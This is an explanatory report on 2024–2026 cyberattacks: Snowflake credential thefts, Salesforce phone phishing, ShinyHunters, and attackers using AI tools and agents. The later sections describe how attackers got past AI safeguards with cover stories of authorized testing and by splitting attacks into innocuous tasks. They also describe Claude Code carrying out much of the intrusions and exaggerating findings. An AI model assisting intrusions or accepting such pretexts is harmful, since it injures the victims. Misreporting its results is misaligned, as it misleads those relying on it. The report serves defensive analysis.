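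The claim is also hard to disprove, because if investigators attribute every later attack to outsiders borrowing the name, no attack can count as evidence that the group survived. Prosecutors in the TfL case argued that "Scattered Spider" described a pattern of behaviour more than a formal organization. On that view, the arrests could remove two experienced offenders and make attacks less frequent for a time, but anyone who could get a help desk to reset a login could continue the pattern.

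Nixon expected the sentences to do little to discourage other boys, and compared the problem to a violent youth gang. She called the sentences "remarkably lenient" because the two had been offending continuously for longer than they would have to serve. While they were in prison awaiting trial, staff found both with contraband phones, and their messages discussed future attacks.

British police want courts to be able to impose Cyber Crime Risk Orders, which could restrict an offender's devices and online services. Commander Ollie Shaw of the City of London Police described them as a kind of "digital prison" that would also help offenders rebuild their lives. The orders' effectiveness would depend on enforcement. Flowers's bail conditions already restricted his use of devices, and he broke them twice.

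## Data thefts from customers of Snowflake and Salesforce, 2024 to 2026

Jubair and Flowers attacked Transport for London by deceiving its help desk and then finding their way around its network. Other young hackers found a method that was easier to repeat, because many companies keep their data with the same cloud provider and log in through the same kind of page. A technique that gets into one customer's account may therefore work on others, without any breach of the provider itself. In 2024 hackers used old stolen passwords against customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses data. In 2025 they phoned employees of companies that use Salesforce.

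Cloud storage also shortens a break-in, because the first account an intruder gets into may already be able to read the whole customer database.

### Old logins for Snowflake accounts

At the end of 2023, hackers learned that many large companies kept huge amounts of customer data in Snowflake accounts that required only a username and password. Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions* (2024) reports that they searched criminal markets for stolen Snowflake logins and then began stealing data from the accounts. The victims included the phone company AT&T. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* also names Ticketmaster and the bank Santander.

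Mandiant investigated the thefts and found that exposed credentials led to the intrusion at every victim that hired it directly. Mandiant and Snowflake found that at least 79.7 per cent of the accounts the hackers used had previously exposed credentials, according to TechTarget. Infostealer malware had taken most of the credentials from computers that did not belong to Snowflake. The oldest credentials dated from November 2020, according to The Stack, more than three years before the first attack Mandiant could identify, on 14 April 2024.

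According to SecurityWeek's summary of Mandiant's findings, the accounts shared three weaknesses. They lacked MFA, their owners had not changed the exposed passwords, and they had no network allow list to limit logins to approved internet addresses. Some of the infected computers belonged to contractors who also used them for personal activities, so a company's Snowflake password could be stolen from a machine its security team had never seen.

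Infostealer collections mix work accounts with accounts for shops and games, so much of the hackers' work was picking out the Snowflake logins, testing them and seeing what each one gave access to. They didn't need anyone at the victim company to answer a phone or approve a login prompt.

Old logins were worth trying even if most no longer worked. Suppose companies change half of their remaining exposed passwords each year. After the 41 months from November 2020 to April 2024, 0.5^(41/12), or about 9 per cent, would still work. A thief with 1,000 logins of that age could expect to open about 90 accounts. A larger share of newer logins would still work. Each working login could open another company's data, so the expected number of successes matters more than the chance of getting at least one. In a phishing attack on a single company, by contrast, the attacker needs one success and gains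 little from a second.

The work still required some skill beyond logging in with stolen passwords. The Stack reports that Mandiant found custom reconnaissance tools written in two programming languages. The hackers also had to recognize valuable data and move terabytes of it. However, working MFA would have stopped most of these logins before the hackers could use those skills.

The number of victims is usually given as 165, but sources differ on whether that counts warnings or thefts. In June 2024, 165 organizations had been warned of possible exposure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted*. Other sources, including Pernet's *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* (2024), treated the figure as a count of thefts. The US Justice Department later said that the hackers had stolen data belonging to at least 165 customers,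 which is stronger support for counting them all as thefts.

Mandiant's evidence suggests that the hackers got in with customers' own logins. Hudson Rock and SOS Intelligence looked for a breach at Snowflake itself, and each found Snowflake employees' credentials in criminals' collections, but The Stack notes that nobody alleged the hackers had used those credentials to expose customers' data. Snowflake had let customers leave MFA off. It has since tightened its password rules and made MFA compulsory on all accounts, which closed that gap for thousands of companies at once.

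### AT&T and the people charged

The hackers stole call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers. These showed who had contacted whom, when and for how long, but not what they had said. AT&T paid $370,000 in bitcoin for a promise to delete the records.

Connor Moucka, a Canadian software engineer, was 25 when police arrested him in Ontario on 30 October 2024. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 to computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy, as Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (2026) reports. He faces at least two years in prison, and the court scheduled his sentencing for 27 October. The Justice Department said the conspirators collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms.

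Moucka left some of the selling to others. Using the name Judische, he told Krebs that he had no interest in selling the data himself and preferred to leave that to "Kiberphant0m" and others (Krebs on Security, *U.S. Army Soldier Arrested in AT&T, Verizon Extortions*, 2024). Kiberphant0m was Cameron Wagenius, an American soldier who worked on radio and network communications at a base in South Korea. He was 20 when police arrested him in December 2024.

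AT&T's payment did not prevent further extortion. After Moucka's arrest, Wagenius posted what he said were the call logs of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris and threatened to release more unless he received a ransom. One of his posts suggested that he wanted revenge for the arrest, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026). He also tried to sell stolen information to a foreign intelligence service.

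On 25 September 2026 a court in Seattle sentenced Wagenius to 70 months in prison and ordered him to pay $294,978 in restitution. He had tried to extort more than $1 million, but prosecutors calculated that he had made only about $1,500 from selling stolen data, as Krebs on Security's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026) reports. Prosecutors thought he also wanted status among other hackers. While in prison awaiting sentencing, he used other inmates' email accounts to get people outside to ask a commercial AI tool about software flaws. The government knew of no evidence that he had managed to use the answers.

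Prosecutors say that Kenneth Schuchman, who had pleaded guilty in 2019 over the Satori botnet, helped Wagenius with the extortion. No court has ruled on that allegation. Another alleged conspirator, the American John Binns, still faces charges. According to Krebs's sources, he has left a Turkish prison and recently obtained Turkish citizenship, and Turkey does not extradite its citizens.

The ransoms were small for a campaign of this size. The $2.5 million total averages about $15,000 for each of the 165 organizations, and AT&T's payment alone would account for roughly 15 per cent of it. By trying old logins, the hackers gained access to far more data than they were able to profit from.

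### One login for many schools

In 2024 Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old university student in Massachusetts, used a stolen login to get into PowerSchool's own systems. PowerSchool supplies record-keeping software to schools. Prosecutors said that Lane took data on more than 60 million pupils and 10 million teachers, and that the company received a demand for about $2.85 million in bitcoin. He pleaded guilty in 2025, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

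To reach a Snowflake customer's data, the hackers needed one of that customer's own passwords. The hackers who breached PowerSchool used a login on the provider's side, so a school district could lose its records even if it had protected its own logins perfectly. PowerSchool paid a ransom, but some districts received new demands in 2025.

### An app approved over the phone

The Salesforce thefts relied on phone calls. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes callers who posed as IT support and often targeted employees in the English-speaking branches of multinational companies. The caller talked the employee through connecting an app to the company's Salesforce account. The attackers controlled the app, which was a copy of Data Loader, Salesforce's own tool for moving large amounts of data. In some cases they had renamed it "My Ticket Portal" to match the story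 they told on the phone.

Once the employee entered a connection code, the attackers could start downloading data. In some intrusions they also asked for the employee's password and MFA code, or sent the employee to a fake Okta login page. They then used stolen credentials to reach the company's data in other cloud services, including Microsoft 365.

Connecting an app also gets around the hardware keys that had protected Cloudflare, because an employee already logged in to the real Salesforce site can authorize the wrong app there. A more direct defence is to let only a few trusted administrators approve new apps, as Google recommends. Most employees then couldn't approve the app even if they believed the caller.

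Google found no case of the attackers exploiting a flaw in Salesforce. A Salesforce spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that such scams exploit gaps in individual users' security awareness. The company had a reason to attribute the problem to users, but Google's advice to restrict apps and data downloads suggests that how customers set up their accounts also mattered.

The callers gained access through persuasion, but their technical ability once inside varied. In one intrusion, they downloaded data in small pieces and had obtained only about 10 per cent of it when the victim noticed and cut them off. In another, they started with small test requests, worked out how the database was arranged and then quickly took entire tables.

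In June 2025, the attackers got into one of Google's own Salesforce accounts, which held contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses. They took some data, which Google described as basic and largely public, before Google shut them out. Google had let a caller's app, or something similar, into the account while its own researchers were studying this method.

These calls began before May 2025, the starting date usually given. Salesforce had warned customers about the method in March, and Google's report of 4 June described several months of successful intrusions. Victims sometimes heard nothing more for months after a theft, then received calls or emails demanding bitcoin within 72 hours. Google inferred from the delay that the callers might have partnered with another group that specialized in extortion, but it did not report observing a partnership directly.

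In August 2025 attackers reached many Salesforce customers without phoning them, by stealing authentication tokens from Salesloft Drift, a chat tool those customers had connected to their Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) at first described thefts through the Salesforce connection in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Two days later they warned that other connections were affected too and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift as potentially stolen.

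The effort needed for each extra victim differed greatly between these thefts.

| Theft | What opened the data | What the next victim required |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, 2024 | A leaked password that still worked | Another working login |
| PowerSchool, 2024 | A stolen login to the provider's systems | Nothing more, since it led to many schools' records |
| Salesforce calls, 2025 | An employee who approved an app | Another successful call |
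| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Tokens held by one supplier | Another token from the same theft |

### Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters

The group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters publicly tried to extort both Salesforce and its customers over data allegedly stolen from those customers. On its website, the group threatened to publish data from about three dozen companies, including Toyota, FedEx, Disney and UPS. Krebs reported that it offered to accept a ransom from Salesforce for all of them or from each company separately.

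It is unclear how closely the people behind these thefts worked together. Krebs attributes the phone campaign to members of Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. Google noted that the callers shared some infrastructure and methods with groups linked to the Com, but thought this might only mean they moved in the same communities. It also said the extortionists probably used the well-known name ShinyHunters to frighten victims.

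In November 2025 the group advertised on Telegram for employees who would give it access to their employers' networks in return for a share of any ransom. The group would owe them nothing if the extortion failed. The original Lapsus$ had offered phone-company staff weekly pay, which it would owe whether or not a victim paid.

At about the same time, news broke that CrowdStrike had fired an employee for allegedly sharing screenshots of its internal systems with the group. CrowdStrike said that those systems had not been compromised and that it had referred the matter to the police.

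Members of the group had used ransomware from other gangs, including ALPHV and DragonForce. That November they announced their own ransomware service, ShinySp1d3r, which they planned to offer to other criminals. By then the FBI had seized the web addresses of BreachForums, a marketplace where ShinyHunters and others traded stolen data and found collaborators.

### The labour of calling

Calling takes more human work than trying old passwords, because somebody has to hold each conversation, answer unexpected questions and sound like a colleague. Google observed that the Salesforce attackers later wrote their own programs and that the data collection after a call was automated. The calls were still separate from that automation, and they limited how many companies the attackers could steal from in a day.

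In February 2026 the security company Dataminr reported that Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters was recruiting women to call help desks, offering them $500 to $1,000 per call and a script to follow. Dataminr inferred that the group wanted women because their voices might make the impersonations more successful. The offer does not show how many people accepted or whether any of their calls led to a theft.

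If 2 per cent of calls succeeded, each success would take 50 calls on average and cost $25,000 to $50,000 at the reported fees of $500 to $1,000 per call. The FBI alleges that ShinyHunters and its associates have breached more than 140 organizations since 2025 and collected at least $70 million, or very roughly $500,000 per organization. Not every victim pays, and some of the thefts needed no call, but the callers' fees would still be small compared with the alleged income.

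EclecticIQ, a company that tracks cyber threats, judged in September 2025 that ShinyHunters was using commercial AI voice services for voice phishing. Such services let a customer set up an automated speaker that can hold a conversation, so software could make the calls instead of a person. EclecticIQ's assessment does not establish what share of the calls software made, or how often those calls succeeded.

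Google's report is based on investigations of intrusions. It describes people impersonating IT staff and does not mention artificial voices. It appeared three months before EclecticIQ's assessment, so the callers may have changed their methods in between. But the best-documented Salesforce thefts are evidence of what human callers achieved, so experiments are a better guide to how well AI deceives people.

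A cheap AI caller could be useful to an attacker even if it were much less convincing than a human. Suppose it costs $1 a call and succeeds once in 500 attempts, a tenth as often as the human caller above. Five hundred calls would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and the average cost per success would be $500. That many calls to a single company would probably set off a warning, but an attacker whose method works on any Salesforce customer could make five calls to each of 100 companies, and few of them would see enough to recognize a campaign.

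### Disbanding and arrests in 2026

In July 2026 a notice on the Lapsus$ website announced that the group was disbanding. According to Lenta.ru's *Группировка Lapsus$* (2026), a Russian news report, the notice's author said that the group had collected many seven-figure ransoms, met its financial goals and decided to retire. The author also said that the group had sold data stolen from the AI start-up Mercor to Chinese companies and would sell one more copy for $150,000.

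The only evidence for most of this is the hackers' own word. An extra sale for $150,000 would also be small for people who had just retired on seven-figure ransoms. It is unclear how many of them, if any, had belonged to the original Lapsus$. The notice also did not represent the whole alliance, and ShinyHunters continued operating.

Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old man in Amsterdam in September 2026 on suspicion of taking part in ShinyHunters. The FBI called him an alleged leader of the group (Kapko, 2026, *Alleged ShinyHunters leader arrested in the Netherlands*). A Rotterdam court ordered him held for at least 90 days while the investigation continued. The FBI's figures of 140 organizations and $70 million are allegations against him and others, and no court has tested them.

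About a week after the arrest, ShinyHunters claimed to have broken into the FBI and stolen data on its agents and job applicants. The bureau said it was investigating activity affecting its recruitment site (The Hacker News, *ShinyHunters Claims FBI Breach, Says It Stole Data on Agents*, 2026). The FBI then urged the remaining members to come forward. ShinyHunters replied that the attack was a marketing campaign and that it had never intended to publish the data (Arghire, *ShinyHunters Defiant After FBI Calls on Members to Come Forward*, 2026). The group may have said this to limit the consequences, but the theft did bring it a great deal of attention.

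In October the FBI arrested a co-founder of a firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. The arrest was part of its investigation into the breach of the recruitment site, according to *FBI Arrests Ransomware Negotiation Firm Co-Founder in ShinyHunters Probe* (Waqas, 2026). The arrest does not establish that he had any part in the breach.

ShinyHunters had already survived the closure of criminal forums and the convictions of its founders, according to Sekoia's *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*. Its other victims in 2026 included Instructure, which makes the school software Canvas, and the American healthcare company McKesson. Sekoia reports that the group now also uses zero-day exploits. The alleged total of 140 victims therefore does not measure what the group achieved with stolen logins and phone calls alone.

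## Low-skilled attackers who used AI, 2025 to 2026

The hackers who stole data from Snowflake's customers had the skill to write some of their own tools. Since 2025, investigators have described attackers who had an AI system write the tools, plan the break-in or carry out parts of it. In the clearest example, an attacker of modest ability got into more than 600 corporate firewalls in under six weeks. Others, including several Japanese teenagers, could already program well and seem to have used a chatbot mainly to save time.

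### More than 600 firewalls in 39 days

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, all of them FortiGate models made by the American company Fortinet. A firewall controls the traffic between a company's network and the internet. Many also run the company's VPN, so an intruder who controls one may be able to enter the network behind it. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes the campaign. AWS's investigators thought the attacker was one person or a small group seeking money, and rated the attacker's technical ability as low to medium.

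They saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The owners had left administrators' login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no MFA. The attacker's software searched for such pages and tried common passwords, much as Mirai had used factory passwords to take over cameras ten years earlier. It got into an average of about 15 devices a day. Some of these belonged to the same organization, so there were fewer than 600 victims.

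The hacked firewalls were much more useful to the attacker than hacked cameras would have been, because their configuration files contained recoverable passwords for VPN users, administrators' credentials and a map of the internal network. The attacker used this information to log in to victims' networks. AWS concluded, partly from public sources, that the attacker then took over Active Directory at several organizations and copied complete databases of credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before locking a victim's files, but AWS did not report any ransomware.

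The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one to write tools and plan attacks and another for extra advice when stuck inside a network. The plans set out each step, how long it should take and how likely it was to work. The tools searched for targets, sorted the stolen configuration files, connected to victims' VPNs and displayed the results. The attacker once gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's network, including working credentials, and asked how to get into the remaining machines. AWS did not say whether the advice worked.

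Other researchers, from Cyber and Ramen, found 1,402 files on the attacker's server, according to Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns*. Some came from sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and logs contained evidence that the attacker also used the Chinese service DeepSeek. The attacker had set up a program that sent stolen network maps and credentials to AI models and got attack plans back.

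AWS thought so many different tools would normally indicate a well-funded team of developers, but the tools were not especially good. Much of the code dealt with how the output looked, and the tools failed in unusual conditions.

It is less certain how much the AI services helped with the first step, since attackers were guessing passwords on exposed login pages long before these services existed. They probably helped more afterwards, when one person had to read hundreds of configuration files and explore many unfamiliar networks.

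### When the victim had better defences

Inside those networks, the attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest attacks. AWS found that the attacker could not build custom exploits, work out why an exploit had failed or think of another approach when the standard one did not work. The AI services supplied accurate commands, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. According to the attacker's own notes, many attempts failed because the victim had already fixed the flaw, had closed the necessary connection or ran a system that the exploit did not affect. In a final assessment of one victim, the attacker called its most important systems "well-protected".

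The firewall attacker moved on to easier targets when faced with defences like these. Lapsus$ had reportedly been far more persistent, finding or buying another T-Mobile account each time the company cut one off. AI made it easy for the firewall attacker to try a great many organizations, but it did not provide the skill to get much further into any one of them.

The decision to move on does not prove that the attacker lacked skill, because moving on can be sensible even for an expert. Suppose a standard set of attacks takes two hours per network and succeeds in 5 networks out of 100. Trying it on all 100 takes 200 hours and yields five networks, whereas 200 hours on one hardened network yields one at most. An attacker who only wants money, and does not care whose, should usually choose the first option. The notes are better evidence of a lack of skill, because they record attacks that the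 attacker tried and could not get to work.

The attacker's failures also show that repeating an attempt doesn't always improve the odds. Another phone call may succeed because a different employee answers, or because the same employee is in more of a hurry. But a server patched against a flaw will reject the same exploit every time, so an attacker with only a few techniques gains more by trying them on many different companies. A company could therefore have protected itself from this attacker with ordinary measures, such as MFA, prompt updates and a login page that outsiders could not reach.

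### A coding agent and 17 organizations

AI played a larger role in an earlier case. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, in a data extortion campaign. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files but did not lock them, and usually demanded $75,000 to $500,000.

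The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions, which the agent received at the start of every session. The file included a cover story that the work was authorized security testing. The table shows which tasks the criminal did and which the agent did, as far as Anthropic described them.

| Task | What Claude Code did | What the person supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Scanned thousands of VPN access points and sorted the results by country and technology | Rules for which targets to put first |
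| Breaking in | Collected credentials and gave advice during live intrusions | Preferred methods and the cover story |
| Avoiding detection | Rewrote tools when earlier versions did not escape notice | The request to disguise malware as Microsoft programs |
| Extortion | Chose data to copy, worked out a ransom from the victim's finances and wrote the ransom note | The aim of making money from the theft |

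Anthropic says the agent made both tactical and strategic decisions. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, went further and told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *vibe hacking is now a top ai threat*. But Anthropic's report also describes "real-time assistance" and guidance during the break-ins, which suggests that a person was following along and making some of the choices. The company published simulated examples instead of the original conversations and did not say how often the person corrected or overruled the agent, so it is hard to tell how much the agent could have done alone.

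The person also had some expertise. Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated, and the standing instructions covered specific techniques for stealing credentials and exploring a network. Klein compared a skilled individual using AI with a team of skilled people. The case is good evidence that AI can replace accomplices, but weaker evidence that it can replace expertise.

Anthropic did not say whether any victim paid, and news coverage does not show this either, because outlets such as The Japan Times (2025) relied on the company's account. Anthropic banned the accounts involved and began developing a way to detect similar activity.

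### Japanese teenagers who could already program

Early in 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 who had met on social media. Japan's National Police Agency describes the case in *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026). Between May and August 2024, the boys allegedly used other people's usernames and passwords to get into a phone company's system and take out new contracts. They planned to sell the resulting eSIMs (digital SIM cards). AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using AI to create illegal phone contracts* (2025) identifies the company as Rakuten Mobile.

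The boys had bought about 2 billion sets of credentials from someone on Telegram, according to Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT*, which summarizes an article in the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun*. Most of these must have belonged to other services or been useless, since Japan has fewer than 130 million people, though Automaton describes them all as Rakuten Mobile logins. The boys used a home-made program to try them on Rakuten Mobile's site. They obtained more than 1,000 phone lines and sold them for an estimated 7.5 million yen in cryptocurrency, or roughly $50,000.

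The boys needed very few of those logins to work. Rakuten Mobile let each customer open up to 15 lines, so they could have obtained 1,000 lines with as few as 67 accounts. The National Police Agency says the company asked existing customers for only a username and password when they added a line. A stricter check would have made the stolen logins much less useful.

Reports differ on what the chatbot contributed. AFP says the boys allegedly developed the program with ChatGPT, while Automaton says they used ChatGPT to make it faster and more efficient. In March and August 2025, police arrested two more 16-year-olds for allegedly copying the method. The National Police Agency does not mention AI in either case, so they may have needed only the first group's example.

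Rakuten Mobile was also slow to report the breach. It knew by 27 February 2025 that an outsider with stolen logins had been able to see customers' private information, but did not tell the government until 17 June, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Administrative Guidance for Rakuten Mobile, Inc* (2025).

In December 2025, police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over an attack on Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés. He allegedly used a program he had created with ChatGPT to copy about 7.25 million membership records in January 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). Police believe he got the chatbot's help by avoiding direct references to cyberattacks. He admitted the allegations and told investigators that it was fun to find weaknesses in systems.

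The program sent about 7.24 million commands to the company's server over three days, or about 28 a second if it ran without a break. The number of commands is close to the number of records, so each command may have retrieved one member's details. A program could do this easily, but it would be impossible by hand.

Kyodo News' *17-yr-old suspected of carrying out cyberattack with AI help in Japan* (2025) describes the program as generated by a conversational AI. But the boy had been programming since elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition. The attack also required a weakness to exploit. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢について* (2026), he entered commands that got around the server's access restrictions. The police have said that ChatGPT helped him create and modify the program, but have not said that it found the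 weakness.

In July 2026 police arrested a second suspect, an 18-year-old company employee who denies parts of the allegations. Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reports that he had taught himself to program from about the third grade and once came third in a cybersecurity competition. Someone had shared the 17-year-old's program in a group chat, and investigators believe others may have taken part, including a boy who was then in the sixth grade. Anyone in that chat could have used the finished program with little skill and no help from a chatbot, as with Mirai's published code.

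That week police also arrested a 15-year-old suspected of cancelling 46,812 customers' accounts on Bandai Channel, a video-streaming service, in less than four hours in November 2025. According to Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service*, he found the flaw himself by analysing the service's data traffic. Unlike the firewall attacker, he had been programming since about the fourth grade, and he kept going when the company blocked him, changing his internet address about 30 times. He has admitted the allegation.

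The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* reports that police said he had developed the malicious program using ChatGPT. The boy's reported statement gives ChatGPT a smaller role. According to Hiru News, he said that he wrote the original code himself, found it slow, and then consulted ChatGPT and finished the program in a different programming language. His statement fits his experience, though a suspect might want to take credit for the work.

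In Japan, 72 of the suspects in unauthorized-access cases in 2024, about 28 per cent, were aged 14 to 19, according to national figures in Miyagi Prefectural Police's *STOP⚠不正アクセスは他人事じゃない* (2025). Many of the intruders exploited poorly chosen or badly managed passwords. The figures do not show how many used AI, but some of the teenagers arrested after using ChatGPT would probably have been hacking without it.

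### People who started with less

A man from Kawasaki, near Tokyo, who had never worked in IT, was closer to a true novice. Police arrested him in May 2024, when he was 25 and unemployed, in what was believed to be Japan's first case of someone creating a computer virus with generative AI, according to The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024). Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024) explains that he used several AI services to help him write source code for a program that would encrypt files and demand cryptocurrency. In October 2024, a court gave him a suspended three-year prison sentence.

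He said he had wanted to make easy money from ransomware, but the charge was for creating the program, not for using it in an attack. To collect a ransom, he would also have had to get into a victim's network, find files worth locking and persuade the victim to pay. Being able to write ransomware removed only one obstacle, which criminals could already avoid before chatbots existed by renting it.

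AI translation also gives foreign criminals some of a native speaker's advantage, at least in writing. The National Police Agency describes a group in India that used generative AI to choose Japanese targets, create fake computer-support warnings and translate them into Japanese. Indian authorities arrested six suspects in May 2025.

Stronger evidence that AI can make up for missing training comes from a different kind of fraud. Anthropic found North Korean operatives using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences. They appeared unable to do basic technical work or communicate professionally without it, whereas such workers had previously needed extensive training. But they were doing ordinary programming, mostly on the parts of websites that users see, with access their employers had given them. An intruder has to work without the owner's cooperation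 and often without knowing what software the target runs.

Getting around the AI services' restrictions seems to have taken little technical skill. The 17-year-old in the Kaikatsu Club case allegedly chose his words carefully, the criminal in Anthropic's report claimed to be an authorized tester, and prosecutors said the man from Kawasaki had used an "unofficial version" of ChatGPT. These cases do not show how often the services refused other people, because someone who gave up after a refusal was unlikely to come to the attention of the police.

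### Which attackers get noticed

AWS could describe the firewall campaign in detail because the attacker had left plans, credentials and victims' data unencrypted on a server that anyone could open. A more careful attacker using the same AI services might have left much less for investigators to find. The 17-year-old suspected of the Kaikatsu Club attack announced it in advance and reported his success live on social media, according to Jiji Press.

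Published cases can make attackers who use AI look less competent than they are as a group if investigators find careless attackers more often than careful ones. Suppose that, of 1,000 attackers, 500 are careless and 500 are careful, and investigators find 20 per cent of the careless ones but only 2 per cent of the careful ones. They would find 100 careless attackers and 10 careful ones. If all of these cases were published, about 91 per cent would involve careless attackers.

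The published cases also underrepresent failures, because a beginner who asks a chatbot for help, fails to break into anything and gives up will rarely appear in a company's report. The cases therefore cannot show what proportion of novices succeed with AI. The man from Kawasaki is unusual because police caught him for what he had written, before any known attack.

Each kind of investigator also sees a different part of the activity. An AI company can examine conversations on its own service, but not what people do with a competitor's model or one they run on their own computers. It may also have trouble confirming what happened on a victim's network, which could be why Anthropic wrote that the extortion campaign had "potentially" affected 17 organizations. A cloud company can study an attacker's servers and tools, but normally can't see the attacker's conversations with another company's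 AI. Anthropic's team also looks for sophisticated cases to investigate in depth, so its examples are not a representative sample of misuse.

Anthropic benefits commercially from showing that it catches misuse, and AWS from selling the security services it recommends alongside general precautions. This is a reason to be cautious about their broader claims, such as AWS's judgement that the firewall campaign would once have required a much larger and more skilled team. The account of the attacker's failures is more reliable because it draws on notes the attacker wrote for private use.

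Those failures also reflect the AI available at the time. The boys in the Rakuten Mobile case allegedly used the ChatGPT of mid-2024, and the firewall attacker used services available in early 2026. The firewall attacker had trouble adapting the AI's plans when something unexpected happened. A later model that could adapt the plans itself might help the same person get considerably further.

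## AI agents that carry out most of an intrusion themselves

An AI agent can read an error message and change its plan, which the firewall attacker had struggled to do. Since September 2025, investigators have described several break-ins in which agents did much of the technical work while people chose the targets. Anthropic judged that the operators in the best-documented case were state-backed, so the case is good evidence of what agents can do but not of what amateurs could do with them.

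### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. If that means four or five, the group breached about one target in seven.

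The operators built a program that divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave the jobs to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked like ordinary security work on its own. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity companies that were testing defences, a cover story much like the one in the extortion campaign Anthropic had described that August. The deception worked for a while, but the sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the group. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the campaign, banned accounts and notified the affected organizations.

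A person began each attack by giving Claude a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, then waited for an operator to approve the next step. Once inside, it collected credentials, worked out which systems each one gave access to and searched databases for anything worth taking. It also kept notes so that another operator could continue the work later.

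| Part of the attack | Claude's working time | Operator's time | What the operator decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | Whether to use the exploit |
| Searching and copying a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | Which data to take |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It based this partly on the speed of the requests, which at times reached several operations per second, too fast for a person typing instructions. The estimate doesn't account for how much each decision mattered. Approving an exploit takes a person a few minutes, but a bad decision at that point could expose the whole operation.

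The times in the table help explain how a small team could attack so many organizations. An operator who spends ten minutes on every four hours of Claude's work could in principle supervise about two dozen intrusions at once, whereas a voice phisher can hold only one conversation at a time.

The group relied mostly on free, open-source programs that security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers, and focused its own programming on connecting them to Claude. Lapsus$ had also downloaded public hacking tools after getting into Sitel's network. But Claude found a flaw at one target and wrote a custom exploit for it, which the young groups seldom did. Anthropic does not say whether the flaw was a zero-day.

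Claude also made things up. It often exaggerated its results, reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed to have found, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. Anyone can test a password by trying it, but judging whether a stolen document is secret or valuable is much harder, especially for someone who knows little about the victim. Professional spies may therefore have lost less time to false discoveries than amateurs would have.

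Outsiders had reason to doubt parts of Anthropic's account. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* notes that independent researchers had found agents relatively ineffective at automating attacks. Anthropic did not name the victims, explain how it had identified the group or publish technical traces that other companies could check. It also sells AI and argued that defenders should use it. But the report was embarrassing for Anthropic, because its safeguards had initially failed to stop the group, and the report openly described Claude's mistakes.

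Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now "potentially" carry out large attacks of this kind. The campaign does not confirm this, because its operators were well funded and professionally coordinated, and they could build the control program, decide when to use an exploit and recognize a false result. An amateur could download the same tools but might lack those skills.

### Eight agents against Taiwan's government, July 2026

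At the start of July 2026, a system of up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking Taiwanese government networks. Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company, discovered the attack, and the *Financial Times* first reported it in August. OODA Loop's *China-linked hackers hit Taiwan in unprecedented ‘autonomous’ AI cyber attack*, which reproduces the start of that article, says the attackers built their system from publicly available agents, including OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant.

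The agents mapped 21 government systems, got into 85 accounts and copied about 2,500 personnel records, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The attack also reached Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, government IT suppliers and at least seven companies in the energy sector.

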